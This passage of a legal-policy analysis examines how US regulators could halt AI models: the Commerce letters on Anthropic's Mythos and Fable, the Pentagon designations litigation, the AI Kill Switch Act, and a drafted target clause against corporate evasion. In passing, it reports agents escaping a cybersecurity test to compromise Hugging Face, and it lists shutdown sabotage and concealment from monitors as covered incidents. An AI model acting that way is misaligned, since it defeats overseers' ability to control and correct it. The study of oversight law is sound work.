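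### Annex A: naming who may have the model

Lutnick eased the controls in two further letters, both to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer.

| Letter | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 12 | License needed for exports and for any release to a foreign person | The same |
| June 26 | No license needed for organizations in Annex A, their foreign employees or Anthropic's foreign employees | No change |
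| June 30 | No license needed | No license needed |

Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the June 26 letter gave more than 100 US institutions access to Mythos, including major companies and government agencies. Access to the model with fewer safeguards was thus restored first. That makes sense if the danger depends on the user, because officials could vet a hundred organizations but not the general public.

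Annex A lists the companies to which Anthropic could export Mythos without a license, whereas the SDN List and the Entity List name companies that are restricted. Under those two lists, a developer can gain time by setting up a new company, which may trade until officials name it. Under Annex A, Anthropic needed a license to export Mythos to a new company unless Lutnick added its name, so setting up a front company would not by itself evade the restriction.

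It is less clear whether affiliates are covered. The sentence quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) covers the organizations in the annex "and their foreign national employees", but does not mention subsidiaries, parents or sister companies. Suppose the annex names a Delaware bank with a branch in Paris and a separate subsidiary in Frankfurt. Under BIS's older approach to the Entity List, the branch is part of the bank but the subsidiary is not. Staff in Paris could use Mythos, while their colleagues in Frankfurt would need a license unless the annex named their company too. Outside contractors would have the same problem, since they are not the bank's employees.

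This narrow reading is safer for a list of permitted parties. If an affiliate is left out by mistake, it can ask for permission, and the model stays where officials expect it to be in the meantime. But an affiliate mistakenly left off a list of banned parties can carry on with the banned activity. A drafter could therefore exclude affiliates from permissions by default and include them in prohibitions.

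Someone barred by such a list would try to gain access through an organization on it, by using its account, taking a job there or buying it. The June 26 letter allowed access for foreign employees of any nationality. Semafor had earlier reported that officials were worried about a Mythos partner with close links to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", but he would first have to learn of a problem. A halt order could end an organization's permission automatically when its ownership changes, and forbid the organization to share its access.

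The drawback is that officials decide which businesses can work and which must wait. European officials and other US allies told Semafor they were frustrated at depending on decisions in Washington. The practice also spread without any order. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company said it was limiting early access at the government's request.

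Even so, a short list of permitted users would suit the critical services that keep running under a wind-down license, because the developer could check the names immediately.

### The end of the controls

Anthropic dealt with the jailbreak by training a better classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks risky requests. The company says the new classifier stops the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic also says that government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

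Lutnick lifted the controls on June 30, relying on commitments from Anthropic that *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) describes. Anthropic would look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on release protocols for current and future models. Lutnick kept the right to restore the license requirement if Anthropic failed to meet these commitments or circumstances changed.

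Global access to Fable returned on July 1. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls this a "fragile truce". Anthropic restored its own services first and said AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft's Foundry would follow as quickly as possible.

The order may have removed little danger. Anthropic tested at least eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, on the single exploit in the Amazon report, and all of them produced the same demonstration. Those models had stayed online throughout. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this result, but the government never published evidence against it.

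The letters also gave Lutnick a strong bargaining position. The first letter set no condition for ending the controls, so Anthropic had to negotiate one while its newest products were offline. The order covered two models, but it ended with Anthropic making promises about future ones. If a halt order stated its conditions at the start, officials would have less room to ask for unrelated concessions, and the developer would know what it had to do.

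### Whether using a model is an export

The June 12 letter cited two legal authorities. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

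The second provision fits a worldwide ban poorly. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported ability to help with cyberattacks gives the concern about foreign intelligence services some factual basis, but it knows of no precedent for using this provision against every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose. Commerce could answer that a Russian agency could open an account through a front company in any country, just as Chinese buyers have used front companies to get chips. This is a reasonable argument for covering many countries, but it does not account for the license requirement on ordinary users, such as a schoolteacher in Canada.

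On the first provision, the four House members asked whether Commerce had completed the interagency review and public notice that they believed the statute requires before officials identify a technology for control. If it had not, urgency might explain the omission, but the is-informed letter could not by itself give Commerce a power that the statute withheld.

The larger dispute is over what Anthropic exports when a foreigner gets an answer to a question. Under the EAR, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. Rozenshtein considers three things that such a rule might cover.

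- **The weights.** These are the billions of numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy. They are the best fit for export control. But they stay on the company's servers, so a control on them would affect foreign employees and not ordinary users.
- **The answers.** The EAR define technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item. Instructions for building a controlled hacking tool might qualify, and the user plainly receives them.
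- **Access to the running model.** This is what Anthropic understood the order to cover, and Rozenshtein thinks it is far from clear that remote use is an export at all.

Rozenshtein concludes that the legal framework was at least plausible on its face, but that to justify a complete ban on foreign access, the government would need to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not be trusted to block the dangerous answers. He wrote this the day before Bloomberg published the letter, so he could not address its reliance on the military intelligence rule.

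Harvard Law Review is more skeptical. The letter named the models, not particular answers, and did not identify the controlled items those answers would help develop. A Fable user never sees the weights or the source code. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access alone does not reveal the item's technology. Mayer Brown adds that BIS's older advisory opinions on cloud computing also exclude remote use of software if no technology or source code is transferred, and that these opinions were still on the BIS website in June.

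Commerce's best reply is that the technology may leak out through ordinary use by distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. An expert can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, with difficulty, yet the EAR do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. Distillation also takes so many questions that it would better justify a limit on heavy use than a ban on all use.

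The essay also raises the defense that the EAR do not cover some widely disseminated software, and Fable had been open to the public. This seems to conflict with the other argument, that using Fable does not release the model. If it does not, it is hard to see how offering the service could have disseminated the model.

The House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act in January, evidently because it thought BIS needed more authority. BIS's November rule on rented computing did not settle the question either, because its duties apply to chips already subject to the EAR.

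Legion LegalTech, a US company with employees in Canada and a platform built on Fable, sued the government on June 23. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports Legion's claim that the directive exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, among other laws. Legion asked the court to cancel the order and signaled that it would also seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). It dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, so the court did not decide whether the directive was lawful. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes one of its lawyers, who said the case had always been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

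No court has therefore decided whether access to a model is an export, and Commerce could send a similar letter at any time. A short order is difficult to challenge because the harm ends before a judge can rule. Congress could remove the doubt by explicitly authorizing regulators to halt "providing access to" a model. Mayer Brown suggests that, under existing law, BIS could publish technical parameters for models of concern in a temporary category of its control list. Developers could then check whether their models were covered instead of waiting for a letter.

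### The Pentagon's supply-chain designations

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over contract terms. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon asked the company in fall 2025 to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without restrictions.

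Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that defense contractors could not do business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military. Two formal designations followed in March. Anthropic (2026) stressed in a court filing that the two designations rest on different statutes.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
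|---|---|---|
| What officials can do | Exclude a supplier from purchases for national security systems | Exclude a supplier from certain technology purchases by an agency |
| Where the supplier can sue | A federal district court | The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, within 60 days |
| Result for Anthropic | Designation held unlawful on August 27 | Designation upheld on September 25 |

Hickey (2026), in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*, explains the direct route to the appeals court.

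Neither statute supported a ban as broad as the one Hegseth announced. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department told the district court that the § 3252 designation applied only where Anthropic was a formal subcontractor on a particular piece of defense work. By that account, an aircraft maker could keep using Claude for its airline business, and its programmers could use Claude under a general license to write software for a national security system unless the Pentagon separately told them not to. The designation under the other statute stops contractors from using Anthropic's models on defense contracts, according to MeriTalk.

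The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) quotes the appeals court's description of the § 4713 determination, which concerned procuring "AI goods or services from Anthropic". Because this wording names a source and a category of product, it covers a new Claude model on the day of its release, which the June export letter could not ensure. Contractors still have to work out whether it applies to them, since some sell the government products that contain Claude and others have only used Claude in their work. The Justice Department's answer about programmers offers a workable way to distinguish these cases, and a halt order should include the distinction in its text so that nobody has to wait for a lawsuit to learn it.

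### Two courts, two results

The district court temporarily blocked the § 3252 designation on March 26. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with military technology during an active conflict. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that at the May hearing, Anthropic's lawyer argued that the law required Hegseth to look for less intrusive measures. One such measure would have been for the Pentagon to stop buying Claude.

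On August 27, the district court ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. It also found that officials had violated the Fifth Amendment by denying the company a chance to respond beforehand, and that Hegseth had violated § 3252. The headline of Kelley (2026), *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, quotes the judgment.

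The court relied heavily on the government's own conduct. The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memorandum, which officials wrote after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. Officials were mainly concerned in the memorandum that Anthropic could tamper with its models after delivery. The government later backed away from this concern and conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because the company had criticized it in the press. Yet Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security, and the Pentagon kept negotiating a contract with the company after the designation.

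The D.C. Circuit upheld the § 4713 designation on September 25 by two votes to one, with Judge Henderson dissenting. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that Judge Katsas, for the majority, found that the designation violated neither the statute nor the Constitution, because the Secretary was responsible for weighing the risks of a new technology.

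The courts applied different statutes and differed in how much they deferred to the Secretary. The district court acknowledged that officials deserve deference on national security but found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its models.

In October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). By then, Anthropic had won its case against one designation but remained excluded under the other.

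### The risk of naming one company

A developer that is the only one named in an order can argue that officials are punishing it. The September ruling means the argument will not always succeed, but almost any large AI company could easily make it by pointing to a recent quarrel, since these companies publish policy papers, lobby and criticize the government. The June export letter was open to the same objection. Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable abilities, and that Hegseth had publicly celebrated the letter as proof that the Pentagon was right to expel Anthropic.

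Naming the company still makes it immediately clear whom the order binds. A regulator can keep that advantage by first adopting a test that applies to every developer, such as a measured ability to carry out cyberattacks, and then naming the companies whose models meet it. The regulator should write its findings before issuing the order, and they should compare the model with its competitors. Officials who are negotiating a contract with a developer should not also decide whether to halt its models.

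A hearing before the order would answer the Fifth Amendment objection, but it would give the developer time to copy its model elsewhere. OFAC gives no warning for a similar reason. A regulator could instead first issue a short order against moving or copying the model files, hear the developer within a few days, and only then decide whether to stop the service. If running the model posed an immediate danger, the regulator could stop the service at once and hold the hearing afterwards. The district court objected partly because the government had shown no such urgency.

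## Whom the AI Kill Switch Act and other AI laws could order to stop

The Commerce Department had no statute on halting AI systems when it sent its June letter to Anthropic. Six weeks later, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill to create one, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917; U.S. Congress, 2026). The bill names no company but would require any company that met its tests to be able to shut down its AI system. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to do so after a serious incident. According to Perez, it is the first American proposal to give a public authority power over an AI system in operation.

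### The bill's progress and the order it would allow

Lieu's office published a draft of the *AI Kill Switch Act* dated July 13, ten days before he introduced the bill. The introduced version has the same official title. Descriptions of it by Perez, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) and the bill tracker PRIA's *AI Kill Switch Act* match the draft on the coverage thresholds, emergency power, appeal timetable and fines. None of them quotes the definition of an affiliate, which could have changed before introduction.

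By October 19, the bill had 12 cosponsors, two of them Republicans. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wants it passed before this Congress ends in January. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws. In September, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that senators did not expect any of the Senate's AI bills to advance.

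Under H.R. 9917, the Secretary would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. There are four kinds:

- Sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- Unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- Concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
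- Loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The Secretary could then order the company to stop running the model, cut off some or all users, or shut the system down. The company would have to preserve the model files and usage data and confirm that it had obeyed. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days.

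Disobeying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. But the draft excuses a violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it, so a company that left a dangerous model running for four weeks because of a software fault might owe nothing.

### Which systems and companies the bill covers

The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at the prevailing price of cloud computing in the United States. As that price falls, a developer can use more computing power before the bill applies. At 400 trillion useful operations per second, an Nvidia H100 chip needs about 69 million hours to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A training run of that size would cost $139 million if H100s rent for $2 an hour, but $69 million, below the threshold, if the price falls to $1. The Secretary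 would have to decide whether to use the price at the time of training or the current one.

A company is a "covered entity" only if it meets all three of these requirements:

1. It operates the covered technology, or a system that incorporates it.
2. It makes the technology available to a third party through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar.
3. Together with any affiliates, it took in at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the preceding calendar year.

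A lawyer at the firm Reed Smith told TechTarget that few companies would reach the revenue threshold, which should reassure businesses that merely use AI. The threshold could also exclude leading developers when they release a new model. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, so it earned nothing from Fable in 2025. If "such technology" in the third requirement means the particular model, the bill could not have covered Anthropic as Fable's operator until 2027. If the phrase includes a company's earlier large models, Anthropic's 2025 revenue from those would count. The draft allows either reading, and a halt law should specify which one applies.

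Unreleased models raise a similar problem. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of an internal cybersecurity test and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. But Broadband Breakfast points out that the test used an unreleased model, while the bill covers systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. The government could argue that the agents had left the test once they reached the open internet, but it would still have to show that OpenAI was offering the technology to third parties. The bill also gives the Secretary no clear power to stop a training run.

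### What "affiliate" does in the bill

The draft defines an affiliate by control, including control by a shared parent, rather than by majority ownership. It could therefore include a founder who had sold down to a 49 percent stake but still ran the company. But the bill uses the term only to add up revenue. If the fictional Tarn Models and a sister company each earned $300 million from the same model, each would meet the revenue requirement because together they earned $600 million.

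The definition does not extend an order from one company to another. The Secretary may order "the covered entity at issue" to act, and the draft does not mention its affiliates, successors or assignees. The TikTok law covers successors that a foreign adversary controls. If the Secretary ordered Tarn Models to stop and it moved the model to a sister company, the sister company might meet all three requirements, but the Secretary would have to send it a separate order. The sister company could object that it was not the entity "at issue" because the incident had happened at Tarn Models.

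A group could also try to split the first two requirements between two companies, with one running the model and a sister company signing the contracts with customers. Each could then claim to meet only one requirement. This argument would probably fail for a seller whose website sends requests to the model, since the seller operates a system that incorporates the technology. A drafter could prevent the dispute by applying all three requirements to the group as a whole.

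#### An honest buyer

Suppose Tarn Models earns $75 million a month from its model. After an incident, the Secretary orders it to shut the model down. Tarn Models instead sells the model files and customer contracts to Rusk Systems, an unrelated company that has never earned anything from the model. Rusk starts running the model the same day.

Rusk operates the technology and offers it to others, but it is not a covered entity because it had no revenue in the preceding year. Tarn Models' revenue does not count because the two companies are not affiliates. The Secretary therefore could not order Rusk to stop, even if the model caused a second incident while Rusk was operating it.

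How long this lasts depends on the date of the sale:

| Date of sale | Rusk's revenue by December 31 | When the bill first covers Rusk | Time outside the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1 | $750 million | The next January 1 | 10 months |
| Mid-June | About $490 million | January 1 of the year after next | More than 18 months |
| October 1 | $225 million | January 1 of the year after next | 15 months |

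Buying Tarn Models' shares instead of its assets would not free the model from the order. If Tarn Models secretly controlled Rusk, the two would be affiliates and Rusk would immediately meet the revenue requirement. The gap is therefore widest when Tarn Models sells its assets to a buyer it does not control.

The Secretary could also refer the case to the Attorney General, who could seek a court injunction. Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, an injunction binds anyone who has notice of it and acts in concert with the defendant. The injunction might stop Rusk if Rusk bought the model to help Tarn Models defy the order. A buyer who completed the purchase in good faith before the court acted would have a good defense.

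#### A small host

Suppose Harl Hosting, another independent company, sells access to the same model and earns $4 million a year from it. That is far below the $500 million threshold, so the Secretary could not send Harl an order.

If Harl passes its customers' requests to servers that Tarn Models runs, Harl's service ends when Tarn Models turns them off. But if Harl has its own licensed copy, it can keep running it. Tarn Models would have to notify operators and users of the order where practicable, but the bill does not require anyone notified to stop. Tarn Models could cancel Harl's license if the contract allowed it. Amazon's cloud division cut off Fable in June because Anthropic asked it to, and the bill would rely on every small host with a copy to cooperate in the same way.

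A very large distributor, such as a cloud company that hosted the model and took in $500 million from it, would itself be a covered entity.

### What yearly rulemaking could repair

The bill's supporters can answer both examples by pointing to its requirement that Homeland Security update the definitions of "covered entity" and "covered technology" by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The department would have to consider a model's capabilities, how companies deploy it and make its weights available, and the need to cover entities whose work could advance AI capabilities in national security. None of these factors depends on last year's revenue, so the department could reasonably add anyone who acquires a covered model, starting on the day of the sale.

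This would work if the department wrote the rule before it needed one, because a yearly update is too slow to cover a sale that has already happened. The department might also be sued over how much it could change the definition. Counting the seller's revenue as the buyer's looks like an update to the definition, but dropping the revenue requirement altogether looks more like a new law.

Small hosts would be harder to add because the department would have to consider whether the costs of compliance, including maintaining a shutdown capability and reporting incidents year-round, might unduly burden small businesses. Congress could solve this by requiring only large companies to prepare for a shutdown, but requiring anyone with a copy to stop when ordered.

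A new definition would not transfer an existing order either. The rulemaking power covers two definitions, not the sentence that determines who receives an order. Even under a well-drafted rule, Homeland Security would have to find Rusk and issue it a separate order to stop.

### Developers in California and New York, and providers in Europe

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Perez finds that neither law empowers officials to interrupt a model, but their definitions provide another way to identify who is responsible for it.

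SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A large frontier developer must also have had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. The revenue can come from anything the group sells. A company with a large existing business therefore qualifies as soon as it begins training its first frontier model, whereas under H.R. 9917 it might not qualify until the model had earned $500 million.

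New York lawmakers rewrote the RAISE Act in March 2026. The new version takes effect on January 1, 2027, and uses the same revenue threshold. New York will also publish a list of large frontier developers. Officials issuing a halt order could use such a list to find the right company on the first day, although it would not show who had bought a model since the last update.

Defining a developer by training also misses companies that buy a model instead of training one. Rusk would not become a frontier developer by running the model it bought from Tarn Models, however much money it had, and Tarn would remain one after the sale. Under the RAISE Act that New York's governor signed in December 2025, before it was rewritten, a company that received all of a developer's intellectual property rights in a frontier model also took on the developer's duties. That clause would have covered Rusk from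 the day of the sale, but not Harl, which has only a license.

A rival House bill, *The Frontier Act*, would assess a large developer and its affiliates over the preceding 36 months instead of one calendar year. The longer period makes it harder for an established company to drop out of coverage after one bad year, but it doesn't address a buyer with no history in AI.

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to a power to order a halt. Article 93 lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose AI model restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider is whoever develops the model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. This definition has no revenue threshold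 and can cover a provider that gives the model away.

Rusk's status as a provider is less clear, since it sells the model under its own name but neither developed nor commissioned it. If Rusk trained the model further, its status would depend on how much. Commission guidelines from 2025 generally treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training, and Rusk could stay well below that threshold.

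The AI Act has a separate rule for high-risk AI systems, which are products for sensitive uses such as hiring. A company that puts its own name on such a system, or substantially modifies it, replaces the original company as its provider. The original company must still cooperate with the new provider. Perez objects that the duty to act can move to a company that is less able to stop the system. A halt order could bind both companies.

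### Perez's survey of forty instruments

Perez examined forty instruments for governing AI to find out how common halt powers are. They include statutes and regulations from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, as well as international agreements, technical standards and companies' own safety frameworks. He left out laws, such as vehicle codes, that cover older activities that now use AI. For each instrument, he recorded whether it lets a public authority order a halt, requires a private party to stop something, or requires a built-in ability to halt. He also recorded what each halt would stop.

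Only seven contain a binding requirement of any of these kinds:

| Instrument | Who can order a stop or must carry one out | What stops |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers, users of high-risk systems and their human overseers; national authorities and the Commission | The running system, but only through private parties; for authorities, its availability on the market |
| California AI Transparency Act | A provider, which must revoke the license of a customer that disables labels on AI-generated content | That customer's use |
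| China's 2023 rules on generative AI | Providers and regulators | Illegal content, or the service |
| China's 2026 rules on human-like AI | Providers and regulators | The service |
| South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency | The running system |
| South Korea's Framework Act on AI | The science minister, after finding a violation | The operator's provision of the system |
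| Vietnam's Law on AI | Developers, providers and state agencies | The running system, or its availability on the market |

Seven in forty understates how common halt powers are among laws. Thirteen of the forty are state statutes on companion chatbots, which largely repeat one another, and several others are voluntary standards or company policies that could not bind anyone. If the chatbot statutes count as one, Perez's table has 16 national and regional entries, and seven of them are binding.

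His finding about the target is more useful to a drafter. Only three of the seven provide a way to stop a running system, and in the EU private parties hold that power. Most of the other provisions stop a service or one customer's use of it, so the same model can keep running elsewhere. Article 93 is the only binding provision that applies to a general-purpose model itself.

The older South Korean law covers the widest range of recipients. An agency head can request an emergency shutdown from anyone who develops the technology, uses it or provides services with it. Rusk and Harl could both receive a request from their first day, regardless of revenue or ownership. But the shutdown must be necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and a recipient may refuse for good cause. Perez also doubts that the power would work in an emergency, because it is spread across the whole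 central government with no dedicated body to use it.

None of the forty instruments covers the servers an AI system runs on, the chips inside them or the power supply. H.R. 9917 would not change this, since its orders go to the company that operates and offers the model. California's legislature tried to go further in 2024 with SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. The bill would have required some operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut them down. It would also have applied a developer's shutdown duty to every modified version of the model that the developer controlled.

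## A target clause for an AI halt order, tested against restructuring and resale

Suppose a US regulator halts Ridge, an AI model that the fictional Tarn group developed. The order prohibits running Ridge or offering it to customers, and it bars the group from training other large models until a review ends. Five companies, all American, have a part in the work:

- Tarn Holdings, the parent, owns all of Tarn Models and 75 percent of Tarn Compute.
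- Tarn Models is the developer.
- Tarn Compute, its sister company, owns a data center and keeps a copy of Ridge there.
- Brae Cloud, an independent host, rents machines to Tarn Models and thousands of other customers.
- Harl Hosting, an independent reseller, runs its own licensed copy of Ridge on machines it rents from Brae.

### Seven techniques against five moves

Each evasive move leaves a different company doing the work:

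1. Tarn Holdings incorporates a new subsidiary, Skerry Systems, which takes over Ridge's customers.
2. Tarn Models sells Ridge, with its contracts and equipment, to Rusk Systems, an unrelated company that has read about the order.
3. Tarn Holdings cuts its stake in Tarn Compute to 49 percent but still chooses the managers, and Tarn Compute starts serving Ridge.
4. Harl goes on selling access to its own copy.
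5. A Tarn employee's cousin founds Moss Analytics, which rents chips from Brae and secretly trains a new model for Tarn Models.

The table shows whether each technique, used alone, would bind the company doing the work or cut off its machines.

| Technique | New subsidiary (Skerry) | Sale of the model (Rusk) | Stake cut to 49 percent (Tarn Compute) | Reseller (Harl) | Front company (Moss) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
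| Names with identifiers | No, though a renamed company stays bound | No | Yes, if the order names Tarn Compute | Only if the order names Harl | No |
| 50 percent ownership test | Yes | No | No | No | Only if officials can show that Tarn really owns it |
| Control test | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes, if officials can prove control |
| Named product | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, because it trains a new model |
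| Successor wording | Yes | Probably, because Rusk knows about the order | No | No | No |
| Duty on hosts | Only if Skerry rents machines | Only if Rusk rents machines | No, because it owns its machines | Yes | Only if Brae recognizes the front |
| Ban on evasion | Yes | Only if Rusk means to help Tarn | Yes, if officials can prove the purpose | Only if Harl means to help Tarn | Yes, once officials find it |

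Naming the product does best because it covers everyone who runs Ridge and misses only Moss, which never runs it. The ownership test does worst among the techniques that cover unnamed companies, partly because it covers only companies that a named party owns. But Skerry's lawyers can apply it in five minutes, while a control test may require an investigation.

Moss is the hardest company to stop. Three techniques cover it in principle, but only after someone discovers whom it works for, which could take years. BIS, for example, took more than five years to list Nettrix.

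### What a court order can already reach

BIS may not list US persons, and OFAC's main statute requires a foreign threat. Federal judges, however, routinely order American companies to stop doing things, and they have a settled rule about who else must obey. University of Iowa Pressbooks' *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)* reprints it. Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 65(d)(2), an injunction, which is a court order to do something or stop doing it, binds these people if they have actual notice of it:

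- the parties to the lawsuit
- the parties' officers, agents, servants, employees and attorneys
- anyone else "in active concert or participation" with them

If the government won an injunction against Tarn Models, an engineer who resigned in order to keep Ridge running for the company would have to obey it. So would a friendly data center operator that knew about the injunction. The government would not need to show that Tarn owned any part of the data center.

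Many agencies have tried to cover buyers as well by adding the words "successors and assigns" to their orders. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces federal labor law, had used the words since 1937. In *Regal Knitwear Co. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1945), an employer asked the U.S. Supreme Court to strike them out. The Court left them in, by six votes to three, but held that they cannot extend an order beyond Rule 65. Whether a buyer must obey depends on "an appraisal of his relations and behavior", and a buyer in doubt can ask the court to clarify. Chief Justice Stone dissented because he thought the words would deter people who could lawfully buy the business.

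According to IPWatchdog's *CAFC Remands Injunction Against Dismissed Party, Affirms Infringement and Validity* (2016), an appeals court later said that an injunction can bind outsiders who either help the defendant break the law or are legally identified with the defendant, for example as its successor.

*Golden State Bottling Co. v. NLRB* (1973) dealt with a buyer much like Rusk. Golden State had illegally fired a driver, Kenneth Baker, and the board had ordered it to rehire him and pay his lost wages. Golden State then sold its bottling business to an unconnected company, All American Beverages, which kept the business running with essentially the same workers and supervisors. The Supreme Court unanimously held that All American had to rehire Baker and share liability for his lost wages, because it had bought the business knowing that the illegal firing had not been remedied.

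Golden State's officers denied telling the buyer about the case. But according to the opinion on Justia, All American had made the purchase conditional on keeping the general manager, who had fired Baker. If Rusk hired Tarn's chief engineer, a court could similarly infer that Rusk knew about the halt, though it would hardly need to if the halt were well publicized.

Rusk would have two arguments that All American lacked. The court thought rehiring one driver was a fairly small burden on the buyer, whereas a halt would deprive Rusk of most of what it had bought. The court also relied on the labor board's broad statutory power to order remedies, which no AI regulator has.

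Harl could escape more easily because of when it got its copy. LexPlug's *Paramount Pictures Corp. v. Carol Publishing Group, Inc* summarizes a 1998 case about *The Joy of Trek*, a book whose publisher had shipped copies to distributors and shops before a court barred the publisher from selling it. The injunction did not bind the shops, which already owned their copies and acted independently. If Harl bought its license a year before the order, it is in much the same position.

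Courts have been stricter with companies that keep serving a defendant after learning of the order. In May 2015, record companies obtained an order against a copycat version of the music site Grooveshark. Within three days, the site had moved to a third web address and then a fourth, registered through a Swiss company. The record companies turned to CloudFlare, an American firm that directed visitors to the site and made its pages load faster.

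CloudFlare replied that its service was automatic and that the site would survive without it. In *Arista Records, LLC, et al. v. Vita Tkach, et al* (2015), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York rejected both arguments. CloudFlare had taken on the fourth address a day after receiving the order, and the judge held that its motives did not matter. Brae, too, would probably have to stop serving Tarn Models once it knew about an injunction.

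Listing hosts in the injunction would add little. In *McGraw Hill LLC v. Doe 1* (2020), a U.S. District Court judge pointed out that a line about service providers was unnecessary if they were already in active concert with the defendants. Imposing a duty on hosts that are not in active concert with the defendants requires a statute.

### The model clause

This clause combines the techniques:

1. *Named parties.* This order binds the companies and individuals in Annex A, which gives their current and former names, registration numbers and addresses.
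2. *Affiliates.* It binds any company in which Annex A parties together held at least 50 percent, directly or indirectly, on the reference date or later. It also binds any company whose board they can appoint or whose AI development they direct. The reference date is 90 days before this order, or the day officials first warned an Annex A party, whichever is earlier.
3. *The model.* "Ridge" means the files whose fingerprints appear in Annex B, every copy of them, and every model that anyone makes by altering them or training them further, under any name.
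4. *The halt.* No US person with notice of this order may run Ridge or offer access to it. Annex A parties and their affiliates may not train any model above the limit in Annex B.
5. *The freeze.* No US person with notice may copy, move, sell or license Ridge, except to secure it as the regulator directs. Annex A parties and their affiliates may not transfer contracts for computing power. Within 24 hours, they must report every affiliate, copy, license and computing contract they have had since the reference date. The regulator may inspect their records and machines.
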